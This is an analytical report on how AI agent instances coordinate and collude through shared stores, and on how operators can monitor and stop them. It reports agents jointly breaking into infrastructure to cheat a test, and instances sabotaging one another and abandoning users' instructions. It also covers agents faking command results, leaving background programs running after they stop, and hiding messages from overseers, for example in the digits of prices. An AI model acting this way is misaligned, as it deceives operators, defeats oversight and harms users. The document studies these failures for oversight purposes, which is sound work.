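Some agents needed persuading. KAM1196A had promised to bring down its target program, reasoning that "we should obey collective", but then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the results could "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A didn't want to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the value to others mattered more. The investigators could not say whether it went through with the experiment. Another agent, EARLY, also hesitated because it still had a very large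 budget. After others urged it to sacrifice itself, it agreed, judging its own prospects "already near zero".

Simple obedience doesn't explain these exchanges, since an agent that obeyed every message would not need persuading. But KAM1196A's first reason for volunteering was that it ought to obey. Its sense of duty to the group, its promise, the expected benefit to others and its own poor prospects all seem to have influenced it, though its transcript doesn't show how much each one mattered.

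An agent could also have free-ridden by letting others take the risks and using their results, or by urging others to work on its task while contributing nothing to theirs. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents doing this. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, and a small fraction worked only on those, but most shared what they found. This is moderate evidence at best, because none of the 12 searches the investigators ran over their full set of transcripts was designed to find free-riding.

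A few agents refused to join the attack. The investigators describe one that found evidence of malicious datasets on Hugging Face, suspected another agent of uploading them, and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes similar reasoning from agents that "walked away", without saying how many did. One agent wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. Unless all the agents that refused ran GPT-5.6 Sol, some instances attacked and others declined despite having the same weights.

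### Three instances with contradictory tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic tested what happens when instances of the same model have incompatible goals. It had seen similar behaviour in real use. Three instances each had their own virtual machine, and a fourth machine ran the server part of a Python program. Each instance had instructions to translate the program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

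Instances of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, and disguised their own code. For example, an Opus 4.6 instance planned to make its Rust program report that it was written in TypeScript, so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended:

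- **Force:** one instance locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one instance gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, for instance by standing down.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the successful episodes, the instances apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

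The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one instance won by force, then reversed what it had done, and all three instances agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

A truce between agents may not be what their users want. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the instances held a contest to see which language performed best. The instance working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

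The contrast with July probably has more to do with the tasks than with how friendly the models were. A trick that fooled the scorer could have helped every agent on the July board, and one agent using it would not have stopped another from doing the same. In Anthropic's test, three versions were competing to replace the same program. Agents on the July board also clashed over things they could not all use at once. One complained that its queue was blocked because another agent's processes kept writing to a shared repository, and that the other agent had ignored its requests to pause.

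But the two cases differ in other ways. They involved different companies' models, and the July agents usually met through a message asking for or offering help, while Anthropic's instances met when their work was disrupted. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it told its instances that they were all running the same model. One Mythos Preview instance worried about harming "real colleagues", so it may not have realised that the others were copies. The experiment therefore doesn't show what instances would do if they knew. Anthropic could test this by telling half the groups at the start that they are all running the same model.

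### What identical weights predict

Instances with identical weights are likely to respond in the same way to similar contexts. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents wrote short stories without any guidance on the subject, and several agents in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". But identical weights don't give instances the same goal when their instructions differ. For example, three instances can interpret "replace this program with your version" in the same way and still pursue three incompatible results.

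Agents that make the same choice don't necessarily cooperate, either. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and all defected (refused to cooperate) at the same time, which sharply reduced their overall rewards. Anthropic gives no scores, but with the payoffs in the earlier example, two copies that help each other for ten rounds earn 20 points each, while two that both stop helping after the fourth round earn only 8 each.

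If the copies' choices matched that closely, reasoning from their similarity would have favoured helping throughout, so either the agents did not reason that way or something else outweighed it. Being copies made them choose alike but did not determine whether they helped each other.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that bad behaviour prompted by an agent's context could be dangerously correlated across instances. Suppose each of ten instances has a 10% chance of joining an attack in a particular situation. On average, one will join, whether or not their choices are correlated. But the chance that all ten join is one in ten billion if they choose independently, and 10% if they always choose alike.

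The July agents were somewhere in between, since most joined the attack but a few refused. Their behaviour was shaped by reading about each other's actions as well as by their weights. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it". Testing that agent alone might not have revealed this behaviour, since it would have had no peers to follow.

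## When does coordination through shared state become collusion?

The compiler instances and the agents on the July message board coordinated in much the same way, by posting claims and findings where others could read them. But the compiler instances were doing what their operator wanted, while the July agents were helping each other get around the limits of a test. The difference between cooperation and collusion therefore depends on whose wishes or interests the coordination defeats.

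*Collusion* is cooperation among agents that serves their joint ends against the interests or instructions of those they work for, or of third parties. The part about third parties needs a limit, because a team of instances that builds a better browser harms the makers of rival browsers without colluding against them. A third party's interest counts only if it is entitled to expect the agents to act separately, as a shopper expects of competing sellers. Three questions then decide a case:

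1. Does each agent choose its actions in light of what the others have done, promised or will probably do?
2. Does this coordination serve an end that the agents share?
3. Does it defeat an instruction, or an interest that the agents were supposed to respect?

The first question rules out coincidence. In Anthropic's game experiment, 18 instances chose the same branch name, probably because they had the same weights and not because they were responding to each other.

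Other papers define collusion differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) defines it as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The paper notes that the usual definitions involve secrecy and often a broken law, but that existing law may not cover AI systems and that it is hard to tell whether a simple trading program intends anything. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. This definition fits agents that share answers in a test, but it fits a price cartel less well, because each seller's owner may have asked only for the highest profit, which the cartel delivers.

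### Four cases

| Case | Whose instruction or interest does it defeat? | Collusion? | What would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared list of bugs | Nobody's | No | The agents agree to leave a bug off the list so that the project looks finished |
| An agreed price floor | The customers', who expect the sellers to compete | Yes | The sellers are openly branches of one firm |
| Copies that approve each other's work | The operator's, if they approve for any reason other than the quality of the work | It depends on the reason | See below |
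| Help with a task meant for one agent | The operator's, who wanted to know what one agent can do | Yes | The operator allows the help |

One instance may leave its answer to a test on a server on Monday, and another may find it on Thursday, long after the first has stopped. If the second instance knows that it is supposed to work alone and uses the answer anyway, the two have cooperated against the operator's instructions without ever running at the same time. If it doesn't know, the test is still spoilt, but the second instance has done nothing wrong.

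### Copies that approve each other's work

Many organisations forbid people to approve their own proposals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian report, recommends extending this separation of duties to AI agents. Two copies of one model technically satisfy the rule if one writes a proposal and the other approves it. But the report warns that agents with the same underlying model share blind spots, and that models trained to be agreeable tend to defer to an apparent consensus. Either problem can lead agents to approve bad work without any collusion.

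Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of faulty changes, and every change needs two approvals. If two reviewers make independent errors, 4% of faulty changes get both approvals. If the reviewers are copies of one agent with identical blind spots, 20% do. If the copies trade approvals, each passing whatever the other submits, 100% do.

The approval rate barely distinguishes these cases. If 95 of 100 changes are sound and reviewers never reject a sound one, they approve about 95, 96 and 100 changes under the three arrangements. An operator could learn more by planting faulty changes and varying what the reviewer believes about their author. If the reviewer approves more faulty changes when it expects the author to review the reviewer's work next, it is trading favours. If it approves more when it believes a rejection would make the author fail, it may care about the author's success. If neither belief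 affects approvals but a different model finds the faults, the copies probably share a blind spot.

In Anthropic's vulnerability search, a separate arbiter made the final decision on each finding, so two agents gained little by trading approvals. This is only a partial remedy, because an arbiter that runs the same model could still miss the same errors as the agents.

The question matters beyond code review because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, many promising methods for making AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating, for example when one system checks another. If the checker and the system it checks are copies that cooperate, the check does little to make the system safe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that nobody can dismiss an agent or hold it liable, so the usual deterrents to collusion are also missing. However, copies can review each other usefully.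 In the Bun project, Claude instances rejected other Claude instances' workarounds once Sumner told them what to look for.

### Three to eight sellers

Agents can collude on prices in three ways, which leave different evidence. In an *explicit* agreement, they exchange messages about what to do, so anyone who can read the messages can see the agreement. In *tacit* collusion, they send no messages. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as the ability of a few sellers to coordinate without an explicit agreement, raising their profits at consumers' expense. In *hidden communication*, the agents exchange messages disguised as something innocent.

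Anthropic observed the first two in August 2026 in a *Bertrand* game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. In the simplest version, the sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest, so each seller has reason to undercut the others until the price is close to what the product costs them. Anthropic's game had three to eight agents. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit.

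When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 wholesale and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round three, they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed each seller's price.

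The listings board works as a shared store because every seller can read the others' entries and change its own. An operator can remove a private channel between sellers without harming anyone, but buyers need the listings to compare prices, and sellers can use those same prices to see whether a rival has undercut them.

The agents wrote down what they had agreed, which is strong evidence of explicit collusion. The evidence for tacit collusion is weaker because sellers of identical goods who compete fiercely also end up charging the same price. Competition would push that price close to wholesale, but Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

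According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Much simpler programs may have coordinated prices in a real market. When German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in areas with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign of collusion.

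### Would anyone punish a cheat?

High prices alone can't prove collusion, because sellers may also overcharge out of habit or by mistake. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) argues that a cartel exists only if its members would punish one that cheats. To test this, Tran and Yu copy a running simulated market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a round. The random numbers behind the models' choices are the same in both markets, so nearly all later differences come from the cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original.

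Some response is normal even without a cartel. In this game, a seller that cares only about its current profit follows a rival's cut by 29–44%. To count as punishment, the response has to be larger than that, and the cut must not pay. The results depended heavily on how the sellers had learned to set prices:

| Sellers | Prices | Response to a forced cut | Did they punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners, simple programs that learn by trial and error | High | 1.3 times the size of the cut | Yes |
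| Small language model trained against its own copies | About competitive | None | No |
| The same model trained against a rival that copied its last price | About the monopoly level | None | No |
| The same model trained against a rival that undercut it | About the monopoly level | Matched the cut in full | In four of nine training runs |
| Nine language models with prompts but no such training | Varied | Usually no more than normal | One of nine |

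The third and fourth rows show why profits are a poor guide to collusion. Two copies of either model earn almost the full cartel profit when paired with each other. But the model trained against a copying rival learned only to avoid cutting its own price, so in a pair of its copies, either one could cheat without consequences. Tran and Yu also found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so an agent's written threats are weak evidence too.

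The trained models were small, with at most four billion parameters (learned weights), and larger ones might learn to punish more readily. The results still affect how to read other studies. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, agents whose prompts were tuned for profit kept steadier prices and shared profits more evenly, even in markets they had not seen. These outcomes can't show whether the agents would have punished one that cheated.

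Punishment matters most for tacit collusion. If a seller would charge the same price whatever its rivals did, the answer to the first of the three questions is no, and the seller is pricing out of habit. An explicit agreement makes the answer yes even without punishment, although an unenforced agreement may collapse the first time a seller is tempted to break it.

### Messages hidden in ordinary text

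Agents have a reason to hide their messages if collusion raises their score but an overseer punishes it. Motwani and colleagues express this incentive as the sum of two parts, the agent's main goal and the conditions attached to it. Suppose an agent scores 3 for its main goal by acting normally and 5 by colluding, and loses 4 if the overseer notices the collusion. Normal behaviour then scores 3, open collusion scores 5 − 4 = 1, and secret collusion scores 5. An agent that maximises its score will therefore collude in secret, even if it has no wish to deceive.

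*Steganography* is the technique of hiding a message in innocent text. In Motwani and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Those models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the ability increased with general capability.

The sender and receiver must settle on a code without the overseer finding out. Copies of one model might choose the same code independently, as they chose the same branch name, though an overseer running the same model might guess it too. One instance can also leave the code in a shared store for others to find. Even a board that accepts only prices can carry messages. If the last digit of each price is free to vary, it can signal one of ten things while changing the price by at most nine cents.

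Undisguised text can also be hard for outsiders to follow, as the compressed messages on the July board were. Hammond and colleagues expect the line between tacit and explicit collusion to blur when agents communicate in ways unlike human communication.

### How patient must a seller be?

Suppose three sellers buy at 10 a unit and agree to charge 15, and buyers want 120 units in total each round. The group earns 120 × 5 = 600 a round, or 200 per seller. A seller that charges 14.99 instead gets every buyer and earns almost 600 that round. If the others respond by charging 10 from then on, it earns nothing more.

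Whether cheating pays depends on how much a seller values later rounds. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. If n sellers share a monopoly profit M, keeping the agreement is worth

(M/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (M/n) / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth M. The agreement therefore holds if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

This gives 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Larger groups need more patience, because each member's share is smaller while the gain from cheating stays the same.

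An instance's main reason to discount the future may be that its run could end. If it survives each round with probability δ and discounts for no other reason, it can expect to last 1/(1 − δ) rounds, counting the current one. The condition is then that each seller must expect to last at least n rounds. If three sellers each expect to last three rounds, keeping the agreement is worth 3 × 200 = 600 to each of them, the same as cheating.

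This assumes the others notice a cheater after one round. If they take two rounds, the cheater collects M twice, and the required δ rises to √(1 − 1/n). Three sellers must then expect to play about 5.4 rounds instead of three. A public board that shows every price immediately therefore makes a cartel easier to sustain.

A difference in patience can also spoil an agreement. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired an agent that valued future profit with one told to maximise only immediate profit. In its example, the patient agent settled at $1.65, below the collusive price of $1.80, to avoid a price war.

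The formula also requires that nobody knows which round is the last. An instance that can see its budget running out has no reason to keep the agreement in its final round. If all the sellers stop together, each expects the others to cheat in the last round, so it has nothing to lose by cheating one round earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. By this argument, short runs with known end points should prevent collusion, unless new instances replace the old ones at different times.

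### How a lasting record binds short-lived sellers

Economists have studied this problem in human organisations, whose members retire while the organisation continues. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) showed that an organisation with no end date gives members with limited careers a reason to cooperate. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved more generally that players who live long enough and overlap for long enough can sustain approximately any outcome that benefits them all.

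The three sellers show how this can work. Suppose each run lasts exactly 12 rounds, and the harness replaces one seller every four rounds. The sellers let each member undercut the rest in its final round, but respond to any earlier cheating by charging 10 for ever. Over its life, a seller then earns:

- 200 in each of nine ordinary rounds, or 1,800
- nothing in the two rounds when another seller takes its final turn
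- about 600 in its own final round

The total is about 2,400, the same as if nobody ever cheated. A seller that cheats one round early gets 600 and then nothing, but if it waits, it gets 200 and then 600. Being allowed to cheat in the final round gives it a reason not to cheat sooner. Cremer reached a similar conclusion about careers, where it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

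A newcomer must be able to learn the price, the rule and whether anyone has broken it. A store that keeps old listings can supply this long after the sellers that posted them have stopped. Later research suggests that the record has to meet several conditions:

- **It must go back far enough.** Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, found that cooperation fails in some games if newcomers see only recent events. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on what players know make cooperation between generations fragile.
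- **Players must not control their own records.** In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), players can choose which parts of their past to reveal, and those that live long enough almost never cooperate.
- **Accounts of the past should be public and cheap to pass on.** Lagunoff and Matsui (2004), in *Organizations and overlapping generations games*, study newcomers with no memory, who depend on what their predecessors tell them. If messages are costly, cooperation also requires members to care about their successors.

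The record may also need to include the reasons for past actions. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) uses a game in which players each act once, in turn. A player who cooperates earns 50 if the next player also cooperates and 15 if not. A player who refuses earns 70 if the next player cooperates and 30 if not. Suppose everyone copies the player before. After one player refuses, the next is supposed to punish this by refusing too, but would then earn only 30, because its own successor would copy the refusal. It would earn 50 by cooperating, so the threat of punishment is not credible. One solution is to treat a refusal as acceptable when it punishes an earlier refusal, which requires a record of why each player refused.

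A false record can do great damage. *Social Memory, Evidence, and Conflict* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2009) models two countries whose leaders serve one period each and care about their successors. If every leader sees the true history, the countries behave like two long-lived players and can't be at all-out war nearly all the time. If leaders depend on private messages and imperfect evidence, near-constant all-out war is possible, even though everyone knows that war harms both sides. An accurate history that all instances can read therefore helps them keep the peace, but it also helps them sustain a cartel.

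People exploit such records less than the theory predicts. When students played Offerman and colleagues' game, which had a 10% chance of ending after each player, only 16% of their choices were cooperative. A second group received a recommendation from an earlier participant, much like a note in a shared store, to cooperate as long as everyone before them had. This raised cooperation to 37%. But when the researchers simulated longer sequences using the strategies this group had written down, cooperation soon fell to 7%, because some players always refused to cooperate and set off punishments that never ended. Xu and Potters (2018), in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, found at best weak evidence that replacing members one at a time helps cooperation.

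Instances may differ from students here, since copies are more likely to follow the same rule. If 42% of players always refuse, as in the group with the recommendation, the chance that five players in a row include none of them is about 7%. If only 1% of instances always refuse, the chance is about 95%. Nobody appears to have run these experiments with successive AI instances that share a store.

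### Do copies with a common goal need any of this?

This reasoning assumes that each seller wants profit for itself. If the copies cared about their total profit instead, cheating would gain them nothing. A copy that cut its price to 14.99 would earn 598.80 and the other two would earn zero, so the group would make slightly less than the 600 it had before. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one announce a plan and the rest follow, since none of them benefits from lying or deviating. Such copies could hold a price even in a single round, without threats or a record of past conduct, so shortening their runs would not stop them.

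This is a serious objection to relying on the patience condition for safety, but it applies only if the copies have a common goal. Identical weights don't guarantee this, as the fight between the three instances with contradictory translation tasks showed. Anthropic's sellers were also each instructed to maximise their own profit. In Tran and Yu's experiment, the copies that trained against each other settled on roughly competitive prices. Copies with opposed instructions do benefit from cheating, so it matters whether they can detect and punish it.

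Some of the translating instances settled their conflict with a contest, and the losers gave up their users' tasks. This arrangement met all three parts of the definition of collusion, even though it stopped the sabotage. Other instances stopped fighting and asked a human to decide. They did not collude, because they left the choice to someone entitled to make it.

Tran and Yu's test for a cartel could miss copies with a common goal, since they may have no reason to punish a member whose price drops for one round. An investigator could instead give one copy instructions that make undercutting clearly worthwhile. If it keeps its price high even though nobody would punish a cut, the cause is probably a common goal or a habit. Another of Tran and Yu's tests helps distinguish the two. They multiplied all prices and costs by ten, which should make a profit-seeking seller raise its markup tenfold.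 The copies trained against each other still added the same half unit to their costs, so their prices came from a habit.

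## How can operators limit, inspect and stop a project that outlives its instances?

Ending every instance stops a project only until new instances start with access to the same store. Even emptying the store may not be enough, as OpenAI found when it replaced its package repository in July 2026.

After agents overloaded the old repository, OpenAI closed the route they had used to gain administrator access and withdrew a login that many runs had shared. It brought a new repository online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The old messages disappeared, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the first confirmed message in the new repository dates from 16:01 on 8 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started at about 21:00 on 7 July, so the agents took roughly 19 hours to start leaving messages again.

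On the earlier boards, agents had mostly written notes as text in files. In the new repository, they put messages in the names of directories, which they could create without logging in, using only the permissions needed to install a package. According to OpenAI, the research model had been in training while the earlier boards existed, so its weights may already have inclined it to look for a board.

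An operator in this position has to deal separately with the store, the channel and the incentive.

Later instances can find and use what earlier ones left in the store. After 13 July, a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its method of signing messages. On 19 July, agents in another test found the repository's key for approving administrators, along with code for using it, in an area that anyone on the system could read. They could then issue themselves new administrator passes even if the operator deleted the earlier agents' accounts, so the operator also had to replace the key.

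A channel is anything in which one instance can leave information for another to read. Agents used directory names and the label fields of stored files. They also requested nonexistent web pages from the repository, which saved the invented names. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the repository, but blocking only that board would have left other methods that some agents already knew.

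Agents could not solve some of their tasks by the permitted method, which gave them a reason to look for help. The wipe did not change those tasks, so the agents that started on 7 July had the same reason.

On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and blocked the ExploitGym test from running. It then cut the research containers off from the package repository and later removed the repository from that environment.

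### Finding everything that is still running

OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that every run of the model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version that had been receiving little traffic. Before an emergency, an operator therefore needs a list of everything that runs a given model.

Programs that an agent starts may also outlast it. Wijk and colleagues found a message that a background script had posted about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. They think the transcript was probably incomplete, but the container may have kept running after the agent stopped. On Hugging Face's servers, an agent had installed a program that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. The program would have kept running after that agent was stopped, and any other agent that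 could write to the dataset could have sent it commands.

Agents also kept files and passwords in an outside user's account at another company, so a copy of the project's materials existed outside OpenAI's systems. A complete shutdown has to cover containers, scheduled programs, login details and outside accounts as well as the model.

### A repository shared by 20 instances

Most operators want their instances to share a store, so they need limits that leave it useful. Suppose 20 instances, each running for three hours, maintain a company's invoicing program through one repository, which also holds a folder of notes and a task list. When the test server fails one night, instance 7 finds a password for the live server in an old file and runs its tests there. Before its run ends, it leaves a note advising others to do the same and adds a task to move every test to the live server, where a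 mistake could send false invoices to customers.

**A separate store for each task** would limit how far the note spreads. If the operator divides the instances into five groups of four, three others can read it instead of 19. Suppose a fifth of readers believe the note and half of those repeat it. Each copy then leads to 1.9 new ones in the group of 20, but 0.3 in a group of four. But a group working on tax can't see that another group has found a fault in code they both use. Anthropic recommends separate partitions for work that doesn't interact, and a shared store when agents need each other's findings as they arise.

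The separation also has to cover services that people don't usually think of as stores. The July agents had separate containers but all used the same package repository.

**Read-only sharing** gives every instance the same reviewed notes and software without letting any of them make changes. Instance 7 could still misuse the password but could not recommend it to the others. Useful discoveries would also not reach other instances until someone published them. A service that looks read-only may still let instances write to it, because a cache that saves whatever its users request is recording text from them. The operator can check for this by having one instance request an invented name and seeing whether another can find it. Serving a fixed set of packages prevents this, but an instance that needs a new package then has to ask for it.

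**Role-based write permissions** would let workers change code and keep their own notes, while only a planner could add tasks and only the operator could change the rules for testing. Instance 7 could report the broken server but could not add its task. These permissions require separate logins. OpenAI had given many runs the same login, so the repository could not have granted them different permissions.

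Dividing agents into roles, such as worker and reviewer, can slow the project down. If each of 20 workers submits a change every half-hour, reviewers receive 40 changes an hour. A reviewer that spends three minutes on each can handle 20 an hour, so the project needs at least two reviewers to prevent a growing queue. Cursor removed its single integrator because it caused this kind of delay.

Permissions should also limit who can publish under names that other instances trust. In July, an agent made OpenAI's repository store the agent's own software under the name of a trusted test program. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used it. Checking the software against a known fingerprint of the genuine program would have revealed the substitution, but someone has to update the fingerprint for every new version.

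**Provenance on each entry** would show that the note came from instance 7, when it was written, and which events led to it. These details help a reader judge a claim, but they don't prove it. If the operator later decides that the run went wrong, it can find everything else that instance wrote and any entry that relied on it. The harness should add the name and time, because agents on the July board could post under any name. If provenance adds 40 tokens to each entry, an instance that reads 200 entries has to read 8,000 extra tokens, so the store could show these details only on request.

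**Expiry** removes entries that nobody has confirmed. If notes about servers last one day, the advice to use the live server disappears soon after engineers repair the test server. A record of a failed design may still be useful after a year, so it should last longer. The time limit should start at the original observation, or instances could preserve a false note by copying it.

Credentials should expire soonest. In July, agents obtained credentials that were valid for a year, although the longest runs lasted only days. For the invoicing project, a three-hour credential would expire when the run ended. A credential that expires during a long task can interrupt useful work, and short lifetimes offer little protection if agents hold the key for making new credentials.

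**An append-only history** keeps every earlier version when somebody changes or deletes an entry. If instance 7 deleted its note before stopping, the operator could still see what other instances had read. Git keeps a history by default, but an instance with enough permission can rewrite it, so the operator needs a copy that instances cannot change. The history also keeps passwords and harmful instructions, so investigators should be able to read it without later instances having access, unlike the area where the agents found the key on 19 July.

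**Human approval of new goals** would delay the move to the live server until somebody had considered it. But if 20 instances each run eight times a day and propose one new task per run, a person would need more than 13 hours a day to review all 160 proposals at five minutes each. The operator could require approval only for goals that need new permissions, affect another system or extend the project. If 5% of proposals meet these conditions, review would take 40 minutes a day.

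An exchange in July suggests that agents may wait for an answer before acting. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another refused because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. But the veto came from another agent, and at least one agent in the attack treated a peer's "GO" as real authorisation. Approval should therefore come through a channel that instances cannot write to.

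**A task queue that can be frozen** lets an operator stop instances from claiming or adding work. This prevents later runs from taking up instance 7's task, but the 20 current runs have an average of an hour and a half left, in which they could do another 30 hours of work between them. A full freeze therefore also stops new runs and blocks writes to the repository. It may interrupt a change halfway through, so the harness should save each instance's last notes where other instances can't read them. Someone can then review the tasks and release them one at a time.

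A project run through a shared store may have no coordinator whose shutdown would stop the other instances, so it needs the kind of stopping rule Anthropic recommends. For the invoicing project, the harness could set an end date after which work stops unless a person renews the project. But freezing a queue stops only the work that passes through it. The July agents, for example, assigned each other tasks on a board their operator had not provided.

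### Reading a record that nobody can read in full

These measures rely on people noticing when something has gone wrong, but a large project can produce more text than people can read. Besides the 70,000 messages and files from the July board, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would contain about two billion words in total. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them.

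The investigators instead used $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, though this also paid for analysis of the messages. They ran 12 searches over all the transcripts. The AI analysts' output was shorter than the full record, but the three investigators were working to a deadline and did not have time to read much of the resulting analysis of team structures and joint projects.

The investigators' search for deception also missed some agents that had faked the results of their own commands, which the investigators discovered in later work. When they searched their early set of transcripts for the agents that wrote 15 messages about Hugging Face, they found three. OpenAI's more detailed search of the same transcripts found six. An operator can measure this kind of error by planting known cases in the record and counting how many the analysts find.

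The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators relied on moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as after asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They also had to search for the author of each message in their samples. Neither step would have been necessary if the harness had stored the time and the run's identity with each action.

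Noticing a problem can take much less work than reconstructing what happened. By 20 July, the part of the repository that held the main board contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million were pieces of messages or files that agents had posted. From a sample of the rest, Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. A person who opened ten entries at random would almost certainly have seen something odd. Rarer problems need larger samples. If 1% of entries are suspicious, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

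### When agents alter the record

An append-only history preserves everything written to it, including information that was false when it was recorded. At least 96 of the July transcripts, about 7%, contained commands whose results agents had faked. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Later methods let an agent appear to run one command while running another.

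The transcripts still showed the steps needed to set up the trick, and the investigators saw little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people as well as the scorer. Some agents also edited the log files inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately.

OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the investigators' transcripts, unless OpenAI means different logs or different attempts. An operator can rely less on any one log by also recording network traffic and file changes from outside the container, where the agent has no access. This creates still more data, but investigators could use it to check the few actions that matter most.

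Agents could have reported the problem themselves, but none did. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. Some decided that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that found a private key in a log posted an urgent warning on the message board, where only other agents were likely to read it. A tool for reporting problems to the operator would be easy to add and would remove the second obstacle, but agents would still need instructions or training to use it.

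### What OpenAI says it has changed

OpenAI's reports of 26 August list many changes, some already in force and others still in development. The most relevant to shared stores are:

| Change | Status on 26 August 2026 | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the written reasoning of agents in training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required | Detection |
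| Pause the activity if responders can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Expected of responders | Stopping |
| End a test automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development | Stopping |
| Halt runs across the company by type of work, agent or task | In development | Stopping |
| Run risky code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls | Under way | The channel |
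| Isolate, restrict or replace the services that agents can still reach | Under way | The store and the channel |
| Reward models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely | Expanding | The incentive |
| Treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate | In development | Detection |

Under the 30-minute rule, responders must pause an activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when on-call staff let a test continue despite its agents' message board. OpenAI aims to notify responders within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. At the July board's average rate, agents would post about 600 messages in that hour. But the agents took several hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to broad control of the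 company's systems, so a pause within an hour could have prevented much of the damage.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so the result doesn't show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar kind of coordination. The system also relies on agents continuing to write down their intentions. The July agents were unusually open about theirs, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning.

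In another test after the incident, OpenAI's usual product harness and instructions made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise do so, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, which matters because the July board began with a single request for help. Some tests measure what a model can do without ordinary safeguards, so they need stronger isolation.

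Rewarding agents for stopping deals most directly with the reason they looked for help. It could also make them give up on tasks that are hard but possible, so OpenAI needs examples of both impossible tasks and hard but possible ones. Some of the ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved may be solvable.

### Deciding when to start again

OpenAI's new response plan will specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The July restart shows why restart approval matters, because OpenAI had fixed the fault that gave agents administrator access but had not tested whether they would build another board.

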